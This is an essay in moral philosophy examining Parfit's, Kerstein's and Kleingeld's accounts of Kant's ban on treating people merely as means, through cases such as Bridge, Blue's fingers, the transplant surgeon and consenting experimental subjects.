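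*Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* objects that Kant refers to consent in only one of his four examples, so it is odd to treat consent as half of what the formula means. Kant's first example is suicide, which Parfit lists among the acts that might be wrong even if everyone could rationally consent to them. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* adds that Kant describes his formulas as statements of the same law. The philosopher John Rawls therefore took rational consent to depend on whether we could will the agent's maxim to be a universal law. Parfit thinks the Formula of Humanity adds something new, but the post finds no adequate argument for this in his draft.

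Kahn doubts that Kant was writing about consent. He thinks the German verb, *einstimmen*, means something closer to "align" or "attune". He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds that "consent" would be strained or make no sense in sixteen of them. In one, pleasure makes nature *einstimmend* with freedom. This is good evidence that the word doesn't *mean* consent, but weaker evidence about the loan, because a lender can consent and nature can't. Two of the other four passages, about a people accepting a law and the members of a society agreeing to dissolve it, are more like the loan than the passage about nature is.

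Kahn also argues that Parfit's version is foreign to Kant because it makes rational consent depend partly on the benefits and burdens that different acts would produce. He finds no such argument in Kant's ethical writings. In discussing benevolence, Kant even suggests that a world of egoists who didn't cheat might go better than the actual one, yet he still holds that we have a duty to help others.

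Parfit could accept much of this, since he cares more about finding a plausible principle than about interpreting Kant correctly. But Kleingeld has another objection that is harder to set aside. Arguing against the philosophers Claudia Blöser and Oliver Sensen, she says that if the test is possible or rational consent, stealing is no longer strictly wrong. Rich misers could rationally agree to give some of their money to people in need, so it would apparently be right to take it from them even if they protest.

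The objection seems to apply to the Rational Consent Principle as well. On Parfit's view of reasons, a miser has sufficient reason to give up money that would save someone's life, and he could rationally promise it in advance without keeping the right to change his mind. The principle therefore doesn't condemn the thief who takes it. Parfit can say that the thief violates the miser's rights, but then the Rights Principle, rather than the Rational Consent Principle, condemns the theft. Yet Kant offered attacks on property as an especially clear case of what his remark about agreement rules out. The same reasoning applies to killing, because Parfit thinks that someone could rationally consent to being killed if this would save five others.

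## Is killing one person to save five treating that person merely as a means?

Parfit tests this in his 2002 lectures with three cases in which we can save five people only if a woman called White dies.

In Lifeboat, White is on one rock and the five are on another. The tide will soon cover both rocks, and the lifeboat can reach only one of them in time. In Tunnel, a runaway train is heading for a tunnel where it will kill the five. We could switch the points to send it into another tunnel, but White is in that one. In Bridge, there is no other tunnel. White is on a bridge above the track, standing on a trap-door that we can open by remote control. If we open it, she will fall in front of the train and trigger its automatic brake. All six people are about the same age, and none of them is to blame for the danger.

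In Lifeboat we let White die. In Tunnel we kill her as a side effect, since the rescue would go just as well if her tunnel were empty. In Bridge we kill her as a means, because without her we would have nothing to stop the train. Parfit reports that almost everyone thinks we may save the five in Lifeboat. Most people think we may also switch the points in Tunnel, but most of those think it would be wrong to open the trap-door in Bridge. Others would save the five in all three cases.

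Parfit argues that the Mere Means Principle can't explain the majority view. The principle seems like the natural explanation because Bridge is the only case in which we use White.

### Parfit's argument about Bridge

Slightly reworded, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Rational Consent Principle condemns only those ways of treating people to which they could not rationally consent.
2. White could rationally consent to our killing her as a means of saving the five.
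3. So the Rational Consent Principle does not condemn opening the trap-door, even if White would in fact refuse.
4. We do not treat people merely as a means if the Rational Consent Principle governs our treatment of them.
5. So the Mere Means Principle does not condemn opening the trap-door either.

Parfit thinks this argument is sound, but he does not conclude that we may kill White. He says that killing her may be wrong, but that neither of these principles would explain why.

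Parfit's defense of premise 2 starts with Lifeboat. If the choice were White's, she could rationally save herself, but she could also rationally send the boat to the five. In Tunnel, she could rationally switch the points herself, since dying that way would be no worse for her. In Bridge, she could rationally jump, since she has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect of the rescue to dying as a means. If she could rationally jump, she could also rationally consent to our dropping her.

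If this is right, rational consent cannot explain why so many people treat Tunnel and Bridge differently. Whether White could rationally consent depends on what White would lose and what the others would gain, and these are the same in both cases.

Someone could reject premise 2 by saying that White always has decisive reason to save her own life. But then she could not rationally consent to our switching the points in Tunnel either, and this would still not explain the majority view. A better objection would be that White has a special reason to refuse to let us *use* her. Parfit's argument is more convincing about White jumping than about us opening the trap-door while she begs us not to. Parfit would presumably say that lack of consent does not make death worse in the way it makes sex worse, since White loses the same years of life whether or not she agrees. One could reply that it is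 a further evil for White to die because other people have decided to sacrifice her.

Many Kantians deny that premise 1 reflects Kant's view. Kleingeld reports that Parfit treats the verdict on this kind of case as a reason to reject Kant's principle, and she lists Kerstein, O'Neill, Pallikkathayil and Sven Nyholm among those who reject Parfit's reading of it. If they are right, the argument counts only against Parfit's own version of the principle.

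They can also reject premise 4, which uses one of Parfit's conditions for not treating someone merely as a means. Even for people who accept it, this premise has an odd consequence, because it clears people of treating White merely as a means only if the principle really governs how they treat her. Suppose the five are friends of Parfit's gangster, who would open the trap-door whatever White could rationally agree to. He treats her merely as a means and kills her, so he violates Parfit's Third Mere Means Principle, while a conscientious bystander who presses the same button does not. But the dispute about Bridge is usually over whether *anyone* may open the trap-door, and the Third Mere Means Principle does not answer that question.

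### Blue's fingers

Other critics reject premise 4 because they understand "merely" differently. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick wrote that individuals may not be "sacrificed or used for the achieving of other ends without their consent", and presented this as the Kantian idea that people are not merely means. Parfit takes him to assume that we treat someone merely as a means whenever we harm her, without her consent, as a means of achieving some aim. On this view, we treat White merely as a means in Bridge.

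According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)*, Parfit calls this "the standard view" in his 2006 draft and raises several objections to it. He argues that we can harm people without using them, as in self-defence, and that we can harm people as a means without using them *merely* as a means. Even when we treat them merely as a means, he adds, we may not be acting wrongly, for example if we are saving someone else.

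Parfit's argument about "merely" relies on a case he calls Accident. A malfunctioning machine is about to kill you, and you can protect yourself only by injuring Blue without her consent. Destroying one of her fingers would save your life but leave you completely paralysed, while destroying a second would leave you unharmed. You believe that only saving a life could justify such an injury, so you destroy one finger and accept the paralysis.

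You harmed Blue without her consent as a means of saving yourself, so on Nozick's view you treated her merely as a means. Parfit thinks this is clearly false, because someone who saw Blue as a mere tool would have taken both fingers.

Parfit then considers how Nozick might reply. In Accident you make a great sacrifice to limit the harm to Blue, but in Bridge we do nothing similar for White. We would have opened the trap-door in exactly the same way if we had seen her as a mere tool. This suggests amending the view so that we treat someone merely as a means if we harm her without her consent as a means to some aim *and* do not limit the harm in a way that makes our act significantly less effective. On the amended view, you do not treat Blue merely as a means in Accident, but we still treat White merely as a means in Bridge.

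Parfit rejects this too. Suppose that just before you act, the machine changes and no longer threatens to paralyse you. You now need to take only one of Blue's fingers to escape unharmed, and you do. Since you are no longer giving anything up for Blue, the amended view implies that you treat her merely as a means. But you would still have accepted paralysis rather than take a second finger. Parfit finds it indefensible that a change in the machine should determine whether you treat Blue merely as a means.

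*Parfit's Mere Means Principles* describes a similar case from the 2011 book, in which you crush one of a person's toes as a means of saving somebody else, and then let yourself die rather than crush another toe. You gain nothing from the injury you inflict, so it is even harder to believe that you see the injured person as a mere tool.

Parfit also applies the argument to Bridge itself. Suppose I open the trap-door but plan to run to the track and throw myself in front of the train before it reaches White. If I succeed, I die for her sake, so I can hardly be treating her merely as a means. Parfit thinks I am also not treating her merely as a means if I arrive too late, or if I am too far away to try but would have saved her this way if I could.

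These examples refute the amended view if "merely" describes a person's settled attitude. But Blue might reject that reading. You took her finger without asking her, and telling her that you would have spared the next one doesn't answer that complaint. A Kantian could apply "merely" to each use separately and say that you used Blue merely as a means when you took the first finger, however considerate you were about the second. Parfit relies on his own reading of the word when he calls this clearly false. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons As Ends (III)* objects instead that Parfit keeps bringing in harm as if it defined treating someone merely as a means, and then shows that it doesn't. That seems unfair here, since harm is part of the view Parfit is attacking.

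### One life against a million

Someone could give up Nozick's explanation and still say that it is always wrong to harm people as a means without their consent. Parfit thinks this is too strong. In Catastrophe, a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people. You can prevent this only by killing Green, an innocent person who is underground and would have survived the explosion. Parfit believes most of us would think that you could permissibly kill her.

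This is why Parfit's Harm Principle makes an exception for harm that is necessary and proportionate. Green's death is a great harm, but it is proportionate to saving a million lives.

The Harm Principle is much less helpful about Bridge. Opening the trap-door is the only way to save the five, so the verdict depends on whether one death is too great a harm to inflict to save five lives. It isn't if we only compare the numbers, but it may be if a harm needs more justification when we inflict it as a means, a requirement the principle doesn't include. According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)*, Parfit admits in the 2006 draft that we have no obvious guidance about which harms are disproportionate.

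Catastrophes are a much more serious problem for people who accept Nozick's account of "merely", because they have to say that you treat Green merely as a means. If the prohibition is absolute, you must let the million die. Thomson accepts absolute rights of this kind, though Parfit quotes her remark that when the numbers get very large, "some people start to feel nervous". An absolute prohibition can also give strange results when much less is at stake. Pallikkathayil points out that if we treat people merely as means whenever they cannot consent to our use of them, it is wrong to lie to a murderer at the door about where your friend is hiding.

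Kerstein writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the prohibition is instead only pro tanto, we have a strong moral reason not to kill Green, but saving the million lives may outweigh that reason.

Parfit's account avoids the choice, at least for some agents. If you would have killed yourself rather than Green, he says, you do not treat her merely as a means when you kill her, so even an absolute Mere Means Principle would not forbid this. But the principle can be absolute here only because it forbids so little. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* similarly objects that his principles do not rule out anything controversial, because people could always rationally agree to bear some harm for the sake of someone else's greater benefit.

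Kerstein also raises the question of exceptions with the victim who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other. But this case seems different from Catastrophe. If the victim still had a strong reason not to use the mugger, she could shove him only when a great deal was at stake. Yet she may shove him even if he only wants her wallet, though she may not shove an innocent passer-by into him to keep it. She also owes the mugger no apology, whereas anyone who killed Green would owe her family much more than an apology. So the mugger seems to have lost his claim not to be used in this way, while Green keeps her claim but it is overridden. A precise principle would need to allow for both lost and overridden claims.

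### The surgeon and the healthy patient

Kerstein's main objection to Parfit's account concerns a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person and taking his organs. The healthy person, in hospital for routine tests, has strong reasons to refuse, but he arguably also has sufficient reason to agree, because five people would live. On Parfit's account, if the surgeon is trying to treat people only in ways to which they could rationally consent, she might not be treating him merely as a means, even if he begs for his life until the anaesthetic takes effect. Kerstein reports that some philosophers regard this as a significant flaw. He suspects that an account by the ethicist Ronald Green has the same implication, because it allows any use of people that they could impartially accept.

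Parfit's argument about sacrifice has the same implication. If a surgeon would gladly have died in the patient's place but her organs don't match, Parfit would have to say that she too does not treat the patient merely as a means when she cuts him open.

Parfit can reply that he never said the surgeon acts rightly. He says only that if she acts wrongly, it is not because she treats her patient merely as a means. To refute him, one has to be sure that she does treat her patient merely as a means, and not just that the operation is wrong.

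Many people are sure that a surgeon who kills one patient to save five treats him merely as a means, and Kerstein says philosophers think of such cases as paradigmatic. In Parfit's favour, the surgeon does show the patient some consideration. She would not kill him to save someone else's leg, for instance, because he could not rationally agree to that. But she decides for herself what he has reason to accept, and nothing he says can stop her. She may not be treating him merely as a means if that is a kind of contempt, but she clearly is if it means taking over another person's life without regard to his will. The objection to Parfit therefore shows that his account does not capture what most Kantians mean by the phrase, but it doesn't show that treating someone merely as a means, in their sense, explains why the killing is wrong.

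### Dropping "merely"

Some philosophers have tried to explain the difference between Tunnel and Bridge without the word "merely". Their *means principle* holds, roughly, that it is harder to justify harming people when we use them as a means than when we harm them as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Guerrero agrees with Parfit that treating someone merely as a means, on something like the Rough Definition, isn't always wrong. On that view, it makes sense to look for the wrong somewhere other than the user's attitude.

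The means principle handles several cases that cause trouble for Parfit's versions. It implies that the slave-owner acts wrongly, even if his concern for his slaves in the midday heat is sincere, because he harms them by using them. It doesn't imply that the gangster acts wrongly in buying his coffee, because he harms nobody. And if a decent father may bruise Grey's leg to save his child, so may the gangster, because both do the same harm for the same purpose.

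But the principle covers only harmful uses. Suppose a man befriends a lonely colleague just to meet her influential relatives, and she enjoys his company and never finds out. If she knew, she might well say that he was just using her. The means principle does not apply to him unless we count the deception itself as a harm.

The principle also needs exceptions. Walen, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, discusses the version in Victor Tadros's *The Ends of Harm* (2011), a book that tries to justify punishment. The exceptions include using people who consent and using people to enforce duties they owe. If someone has wrongfully created a threat, we may harm him to stop it, which would explain why the victim may shove the mugger. Tadros goes further and argues that the state may harm convicted offenders to deter others. Walen accepts the point about stopping threats but doubts that it justifies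 punishing someone, after the harm is done, to protect people from other offenders.

Tadros's principle is not absolute. He thinks that using a person merely as a means acts as a "multiplier" on the significance of the harm, and that we may kill one person in this way to save a million. He also thinks we may not kill one to save five, so the multiplier for a death must be at least five and less than a million. To make the principle precise, someone would have to specify where the multiplier falls in this enormous range.

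### Involving someone without intending harm

Warren Quinn's version comes from the doctrine of double effect, a principle usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. Under this principle, we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when we could not permissibly cause the same harm as a means. It is hard to say what counts as the means. In Bridge, we need White's body to hit the train, but we do not need her to die, since the rescue would go just as well if she survived. On a narrow enough view of what we intend, her death is only a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, says that on such a narrow view the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

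Quinn's solution is to ask whether we intend to involve the victim, rather than whether we intend the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that he distinguishes direct from indirect harmful agency. An agent harms someone directly if the harm comes, at least in part, from his deliberately involving her in something to further his purpose through her involvement. In Bridge we deliberately involve White, and the involvement kills her, so the harm is direct whether or not we also intend her death. In Tunnel we have no use for White, so the harm is indirect. Quinn holds that direct harm needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect harm does, not that it is always wrong.

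Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives a "vaguely Kantian" reason for the distinction. Choosing to harm someone directly involves an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes". This is close to what Kantians want "merely" to express, and it fits the surgeon well, because she can have many scruples about her patient and still presume that his organs are available.

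But Quinn's definition also covers many innocent acts. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient's life deliberately involves him in it, and he may die as a result. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends deliberately involves himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* concludes that the doctrine cannot explain why acts like these are permissible. An earlier version of the entry is more sympathetic, and suggests that the doctrine may be easier to defend if it doesn't have to justify self-sacrifice and self-defence. That seems reasonable, since, unlike White, the patient has normally agreed to the operation and the soldier has chosen his own death.

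Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raises a more troubling objection. Quinn's defence of the doctrine traces the wrong to an agent's objectionable reasons, but people can also have such reasons for acts that the doctrine is supposed to permit. The defence then implies that these acts are wrong.

### Intentions or causes?

Tadros faces the same difficulty. Suppose the bystander in Tunnel hates White and switches the points to kill her, knowing that this will also save the five. Tadros thinks that whether an agent uses someone as a means depends on the agent's plans and intentions. He also thinks that an act is permissible if it is "an option for a person who is properly motivated". Since a properly motivated person could switch the points, this seems to permit the hateful bystander's act. But Tadros says that the bystander's intention makes it wrong.

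Walen finds this implausible. On Tadros's view, the hateful bystander seems to act at least as badly as someone who opens the trap-door in Bridge in order to save five people. Walen says that the hateful bystander is exploiting a moral loophole, which is odious but not as bad as murder. Tadros himself acknowledges that focusing on motives has some awkward consequences. If a bystander asked whether she might switch the points, we would have to say that it depends on what her motive would be. And a kind but clumsy bystander might have to stop a hateful but skilful one from switching the points, so that he could try to do the same thing with a better motive.

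Tadros suggested to Walen that the hateful bystander's wrong is less serious because switching the points is a *kind of act* that a well-motivated person could perform. Walen replies that it is the same kind of act, whoever does it, because of the way it causes the death. If the way it causes the death explains why the wrong is less serious, the principle is no longer about intentions.

One could instead say that we use people whenever they are a causal means to the good that would justify our act, whatever we intend. Tadros and Walen both reject this reading. In *Transcending the Means Principle*, Walen (2014) replaces the means principle with the Restricting Claims Principle. The claim of someone our act affects is restricting if respecting it would leave others worse off than if that person were absent. Walen thinks that restricting claims are substantially weaker. White's claim is restricting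 in Tunnel, because if she weren't there, we could switch the points and save the five. In Bridge, the five would die if she weren't there, so her claim isn't restricting and keeps its full strength.

This explains the majority view without mentioning anyone's motives, but Walen later decided that he had used the wrong comparison. In *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited*, he asks whether the person's claim concerns property that we need to use, rather than what we could do if the person were absent. We need White's body, which belongs to her, to stop the train in Bridge, whereas we need only the points in Tunnel.

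Any version like this depends on who is entitled to what. Ferzan (2018), in *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*, considers a sleeping man whose body happens to shield five people from harm. She argues that he may get up, and that others may wake or move him, because the five are not entitled to have him as a shield. Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Treating People as Tools*, holds that we cannot tell which acts the constraint on using people rules out without an independent account of people's claims.

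If the principle protects what belongs to people, it may protect more than their bodies. Jonathan Quong extends it to property that people rightfully own. On his view, we must know who rightfully owns a boat before we can tell whether taking it to rescue the five wrongs anyone in this way. *The scope of the means principle* (2021) objects that questions about fair ownership do not come first, and that our views about property and defensive harm should inform each other.

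## Is it enough to use people only with their actual consent?

However we decide what belongs to whom, we may usually use what belongs to other people if they agree to it. A surgeon may take a kidney from a willing donor, but not from an unwilling one. This suggests that we use someone merely as a means if we use them without their actual consent, which is a much simpler definition than any based on what people *could* agree to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein cites Nozick and Scanlon for this idea. By this definition, the false promisor uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender has not agreed to give his money away. Whoever opens the trap-door in Bridge also uses White merely as a means, because she has not agreed to fall in front of the train. It makes no difference what she had sufficient reason to agree to.

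People can say yes without really consenting, for instance because someone has lied to them. O'Neill raised this as a problem for definitions based on actual consent. Kleingeld replies, reasonably, that we only need to specify what makes consent genuine. Other cases are harder to deal with.

### Shade and an unconscious patient

Suppose the sun is in your eyes, so you move to a spot where a stranger's body blocks the light. You are using the stranger without his consent, so on the simple definition you are using him merely as a means. If Kant's prohibition is absolute, it is then wrong for you to move there. Kerstein takes this case from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen.

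Someone who agrees with Kaufmann that only participation matters could deny that this use is morally important, because you need the stranger's body and not anything he does. But this reply doesn't apply to the hiker whom the lost young men secretly followed down the mountain, because they relied on what he was doing and didn't ask him either.

Kerstein also describes a patient who arrives in an emergency room unconscious and badly injured. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment could save him, so she includes him in a study of a new technique for preventing blood loss. It is easier to say that she uses her patient than that the passer-by in the park uses the jogger, because the patient also serves the study. He hasn't consented, but it is hard to believe that she should have let him die.

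Paul Formosa keeps the requirement of actual consent but adds exceptions. According to Kerstein's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these cover people who are not competent to consent, people who are rationally required to consent (perhaps to preserve their own lives), and people who are rationally forbidden to consent (perhaps to becoming someone's slave).

The exception for people who are not competent covers the physician's patient. But it can't simply remove the consent requirement, because the drugged man whom a stranger assaults isn't competent either. We need another test for what we may do to people who cannot consent, such as what they would have reason to accept. The exception for people whom reason requires to consent is open to the objection about rich misers, who arguably ought to agree to give away some of their money. Kleingeld rejects this exception, holding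 that we use people merely as means if we trick them into contributing to a good cause, even if they ought to have contributed.

The exception about slavery must mean that slaves' consent, if they gave it, would not clear the slave-owner. It would be absurd to excuse him from needing their consent because they ought not to give it. Kerstein points out that none of the exceptions applies to the stranger who blocks the sun. The stranger is awake and competent, and reason presumably neither requires nor forbids him to agree.

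### When people consent and it still seems wrong

Kerstein takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Davis in which a mother cannot afford to give her children a good education. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave, and she agrees. She may understand exactly how he will use her and why. He also doesn't coerce her, if coercing people means threatening to make them worse off than they would be without you. So she seems to give voluntary, informed consent, but many people would still say he uses her merely as a means.

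Another woman who takes a dull office job to pay the same school fees may need the money just as badly, but we don't think her employer uses her merely as a means. The difference seems to lie in what each woman has agreed to, rather than in the first woman's need making her consent less than voluntary.

In Kerstein's other example, an elderly salesman believes his company is keeping its latest sales leads from him to force him into retirement. The office manager has the password to the leads database. He tells her he needs to close some deals and threatens to tell the whole office that she is a lesbian unless she gets him the leads. Almost everyone there already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat for an ill-advised joke and gets him the leads.

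The salesman has just tried to blackmail the manager, but she knows what he wants and why, and the threat plays no part in her decision. She therefore gives him her voluntary, informed consent. Kerstein notes that some philosophers would criticize only the salesman's attitude. If his act was wrong too, it wronged the manager without harming her.

Kerstein uses this case to distinguish two kinds of account. A patient-focused account is based on facts about the person used, such as whether the manager really consented. She did, so this account clears the salesman. An agent-focused account is based on facts about the user, and the test might be whether it was reasonable for him to believe that she consented voluntarily. A belief is reasonable in this sense if the believer's situation, including his upbringing and mental limitations, justifies it. The salesman had good reason to think that he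 had forced her, so this account does not clear him.

Changing the focus does not help with the mother's case, because she knows what she is agreeing to and the rich man can reasonably believe that she does.

### Kleingeld's three clauses

Kleingeld also focuses on the agent, but she looks beyond the agent's beliefs about consent to the part that consent plays in the agent's reasoning. On her definition, you are using someone merely as a means exactly when:

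1. that person serves as your means to some end of your own;
2. you do not, on moral principle, make this use depend on the person's consent;
3. "consent" here means genuine, actual consent to your using the person in this particular way for this end.

The first clause relies on Kleingeld's view that you use people only if they serve your ends in your own reasoning. Under the second, even if the person consents, you must have been committed to doing without them if they refused. That means finding some other acceptable means, postponing your plan or, unless morality requires you to pursue the end, giving it up. Kleingeld describes this condition as a "general rider" on a person's practical reasoning, so you needn't write it into every maxim you act on.

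Under the third clause, people must agree to the use you want to make of them. Their agreement with your maxim isn't enough, though it would be under O'Neill's test. An employer's maxim may be to offer fair terms to everyone he hires, and an applicant may wholeheartedly approve of it. He still can't put her to work unless she takes the job, and she may prefer another one with better pay.

For this agreement to be genuine, the people you use have to be competent and mature enough to give it. They also have to know what end they will serve, how you will use them, and what this will require of them. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, and whether agreeing to a general policy covers each application of it. Diners, for example, don't ask each waiter whether he minds bringing the soup, so they avoid using him merely as a means only if his taking the job counts as consent.

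Kleingeld has evidence beyond the example of the lender that Kant meant actual consent. While writing the *Groundwork*, Kant taught a course on natural law. According to a surviving transcript, he told his students that when he makes a contract with a servant, the servant must also be an end and not merely a means, and added, "He must also will it." In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that a loan requires both parties to declare their will at the same time. Without the lender's real consent, the transaction is misappropriation rather than a loan. Kant also says there that servants keep the right to end their contracts.

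This is good evidence that Kant thought we need people's actual consent to use them, but weaker evidence that making our use of them depend on their consent is enough to avoid using them merely as means. Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, points out that for Kant, two unmarried people who have sex use each other as mere means, however willing they both are. Each might refuse, on principle, to touch an unwilling partner, and would then satisfy Kleingeld's definition but not Kant. Kahn argues that someone who held this view of sex can't have thought that consent was the test, though he doesn't defend the view himself. He adds that servile people might agree to let others use them as mere means.

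Kleingeld says that people ought not to agree to some things, such as becoming an accomplice in a deception or selling themselves into slavery, and concludes that others ought not to ask them to. This may explain why asking is wrong, but someone who asks and would accept a refusal still does not seem to meet the definition of using a person merely as a means.

### One willing subject

Kleingeld's main argument for the second clause is a case in which someone's consent makes no difference to the person using him. A dictator subjects people from the ethnic group she is annihilating to dangerous medical experiments that promise great benefits to the rest of humanity. One of them, a radical utilitarian, genuinely consents because he believes that these benefits vastly outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs with contempt when she hears about it. She had assumed that nobody would consent,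 and she doesn't care whether anyone does.

On the simple definition, the dictator uses every one of these people merely as a means except the utilitarian. Kleingeld finds this odd, because the dictator treats the utilitarian in the same way as the others, for the same reason, and would have done so whatever he said. On Kleingeld's own definition, the dictator uses all of them merely as means.

Whether the utilitarian's consent changes anything also depends on how consent works. According to *Consent, uptake, and wronging*, most philosophers who write about the ethics of consent think that it can release other people from a duty even if they don't take it up. On that view, the utilitarian gave the dictator permission, even though she ignored it. If something is still wrong with how she uses him, the reason can't be that she lacked his permission. The article argues instead that people gain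 a permission only if they take up the consent they are offered. If so, the dictator never gained one, which gives Kleingeld's verdict some support that doesn't depend on how we interpret Kant.

Kleingeld applies the same reasoning to slavery. If a slave-owner decided, on principle, to use his slaves only with their consent, they would effectively no longer be his slaves. So anyone who owns slaves uses them merely as means, even if they happen to agree to what he makes them do, and even if he lets them rest at midday, since whether they rest is still up to him. This is a better answer to Kamm's example than Parfit's, because it doesn't depend on how much the owner cares about his slaves.

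If the mother literally becomes the rich man's slave, he must intend to go on using her even if she changes her mind, so he uses her merely as a means despite her agreement. If she can leave whenever she likes, and he would accept this on principle, she is closer to a servant on terrible terms, and much of what was shocking about the arrangement is gone, though perhaps not all.

### A dictator who prefers volunteers

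Claudia Blöser's comment *On the Limits of Actual Consent* appeared in a German journal in 2024, with a reply by Kleingeld. As Kleingeld reports Blöser's objection, people can actually consent to being used merely as means, so actual consent can't be enough to make a use permissible. Blöser imagines a dictator whose maxim is to experiment only on people who consent, apparently because the dictator is confident of finding enough willing utilitarians. Surely this dictator uses her volunteers merely as means. Kleingeld had already considered a similar case in *Kantian Review*, in which a dictator experiments only on people who consent because she finds this funny, and would choose the ones who protested most loudly if she felt like it.

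Kleingeld agrees, but denies that her definition implies otherwise. The dictator doesn't satisfy the second clause, because she chooses volunteers to save herself trouble, not on moral principle. Kleingeld adds that someone who properly valued human beings as ends would not be a genocidal dictator.

This answers the example, but "moral principle" could still mean two things. A doctor who works for a murderous regime might sincerely and firmly believe that nobody should experiment on people without their consent, yet do nothing about the murders. If any sincere moral belief about consent is enough, he doesn't use his volunteers merely as means, and something else must explain what is wrong with his work. That seems defensible. If he must also value his volunteers fully as ends in themselves, he probably fails the test, but then consent is only a small part of it. The rest is close to Chappell's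 Full Appreciation Principle, and it is just as unclear what it requires.

The difference between principle and convenience matters to Kleingeld because she connects the prohibition to Kant's idea of freedom as independence from another person's arbitrary choice, an idea he shares with the republican tradition in political theory. People aren't free in this sense if somebody else has unilateral power over them, however that person uses it. The volunteers aren't free because their treatment depends on the dictator's preferences, which could change at any time.

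Blöser also objects that actual consent can't explain what is wrong with exploitation. People agree to buy overpriced water from someone who takes advantage of their thirst, and to work in sweatshops. Kleingeld answers that consent under such duress isn't genuine, though she allows that this is debatable. She stresses that the sweatshop owner sets his wages low because he knows his workers have no alternative.

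But a decent employer might open a factory in the same town and pay good wages. His workers need an income just as badly, and their only alternative is the sweatshop. If having no good alternative makes consent worthless, their consent to his offer seems worthless too. If it doesn't, the sweatshop owner is at fault for offering unfair terms, and we need a view about which terms are fair before we can decide whose consent is genuine.

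### Mistaken and presumed consent

Schumski asks whether it is enough for agents to *believe* that they have someone's consent, or whether the belief must also be true. Kleingeld defends the view that belief is enough, which Schumski calls "radical", using an example of two medical researchers.

Immanuela is committed to experimenting only on people who have given genuine consent, and she takes proper care to get it. One woman's identical twin fools Immanuela by consenting in her sister's place. Kleingeld thinks that Immanuela acted correctly and did not use the woman merely as a means. Maleficent often experiments on people even when she is sure that they have not consented. This time her subjects have consented, but to Maleficent's twin, who kept the records to herself. Kleingeld thinks that Maleficent still uses them merely as means.

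The woman who never agreed to anything could fairly say that somebody had used her, but her complaint is most naturally against her sister. Although the verdict on Immanuela may seem unfair to this woman, it would be strange to put Immanuela in the same class as Maleficent.

The same reasoning applies to a passenger whose cab driver is under hypnosis. According to *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kleingeld's definition implies that the passenger uses the driver merely as a means, since the driver isn't competent and his apparent consent isn't genuine. Her 2024 reply rules this out. The passenger couldn't have known about the hypnosis, and if he would have found another cab had the driver refused, he is in the same position as Immanuela.

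However, an honest belief that someone consents is not always an excuse. Schumski describes a man who has sex with a woman believing that she consents, although he should see from her discomfort that she doesn't, or not genuinely. Kleingeld says that he is responsible for obtaining genuine consent, and that he uses her merely as a means if he believes he has it only because he pressured her into saying yes or didn't take her no seriously. This is surely right, but it means that to apply the definition we have to judge how careful the man should have been, as well as find out what he believed.

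For people who can't answer, Kleingeld relies on presumed consent, as she does with the collapsed jogger. She replies in the same way to Kerstein about the emergency room. The physician may presume that her patient wants the treatment if it is his only chance of survival. She may not presume that he wants to take part in the study, but researchers would normally ask him as soon as possible and remove his data if he refused. This fits the second clause well, because the physician can make her use of him depend on his consent before she knows whether he will give it, as long as she is ready to undo what she can.

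Sensen describes a "quick thinker" who moves other people's bodies without their consent, for his own purposes, in a way that happens to benefit them. Sensen thinks the quick thinker acts rightly. Kleingeld replies that the man should have asked, and that the good results don't excuse him. If there was no time to ask, she says, one could perhaps argue for presuming consent.

We could usually presume consent in the sunshade case too, since few people mind where their shadow falls. But if this stranger does mind and tells you to stop using him for shade, Kleingeld's definition implies that you must move, because you would otherwise be using him against his will. It is hard to see why you should have to move when he can walk away.

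Her remarks about freedom suggest a solution. If the prohibition is really against subjecting people to our own discretion, it shouldn't apply to you when you stand in someone's shadow, because you don't gain any power over him. Nor should it apply to the young men who followed the hiker. But the definition mentions only use and consent. To add a condition about power, we would have to specify when using someone amounts to having power over him, and this may depend on what he has a right to control.

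### Wrongs in which nobody uses anybody

Sensen also objects that the prohibition, as Kleingeld interprets it, covers too little. His example is a mine whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld answers that if the mine's owner was only careless, he did not use his neighbour, but he still violated the other part of Kant's formula by failing to promote her humanity as an end. Kleingeld doesn't consider this limit a defect, because Kant didn't intend the prohibition on using people merely as means to cover every wrong.

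Schumski pressed the same point with the example of reckless driving. People who speed for fun don't use anyone, yet we don't think morality leaves them any leeway. Kant links strict duties to the prohibition on using people merely as means. He links the duty to help, which leaves some choice about when and whom to help, to the command to treat people as ends. So it may seem that the ban on speeding can't be strict. Kleingeld replies that we have leeway only in how we act on a good maxim, such as helping others. We have no leeway to act on a bad maxim, and she thinks anyone who speeds for fun is acting on one.

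This answer assumes that Kant's formula gives us duties to people we aren't using, which Martin Sticker questioned. In *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, he proposes applying "never merely as a means" to how we *use* people and "as an end" to how we *treat* them. Kleingeld's 2024 reply comes close to accepting this. Sticker thinks even the divided version has a problem, but it is an improvement, because without the division neither part of the formula would cover the careless mine owner.

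### The gangster's coffee again

Parfit's gangster buys coffee from a willing seller, so under the simple definition he doesn't use her merely as a means. Under Kleingeld's definition he does, because he uses her to get coffee without making that use depend, as a matter of principle, on her consent. He would rob her if it were worth the trouble. Maleficent likewise uses people merely as means even though they have in fact consented.

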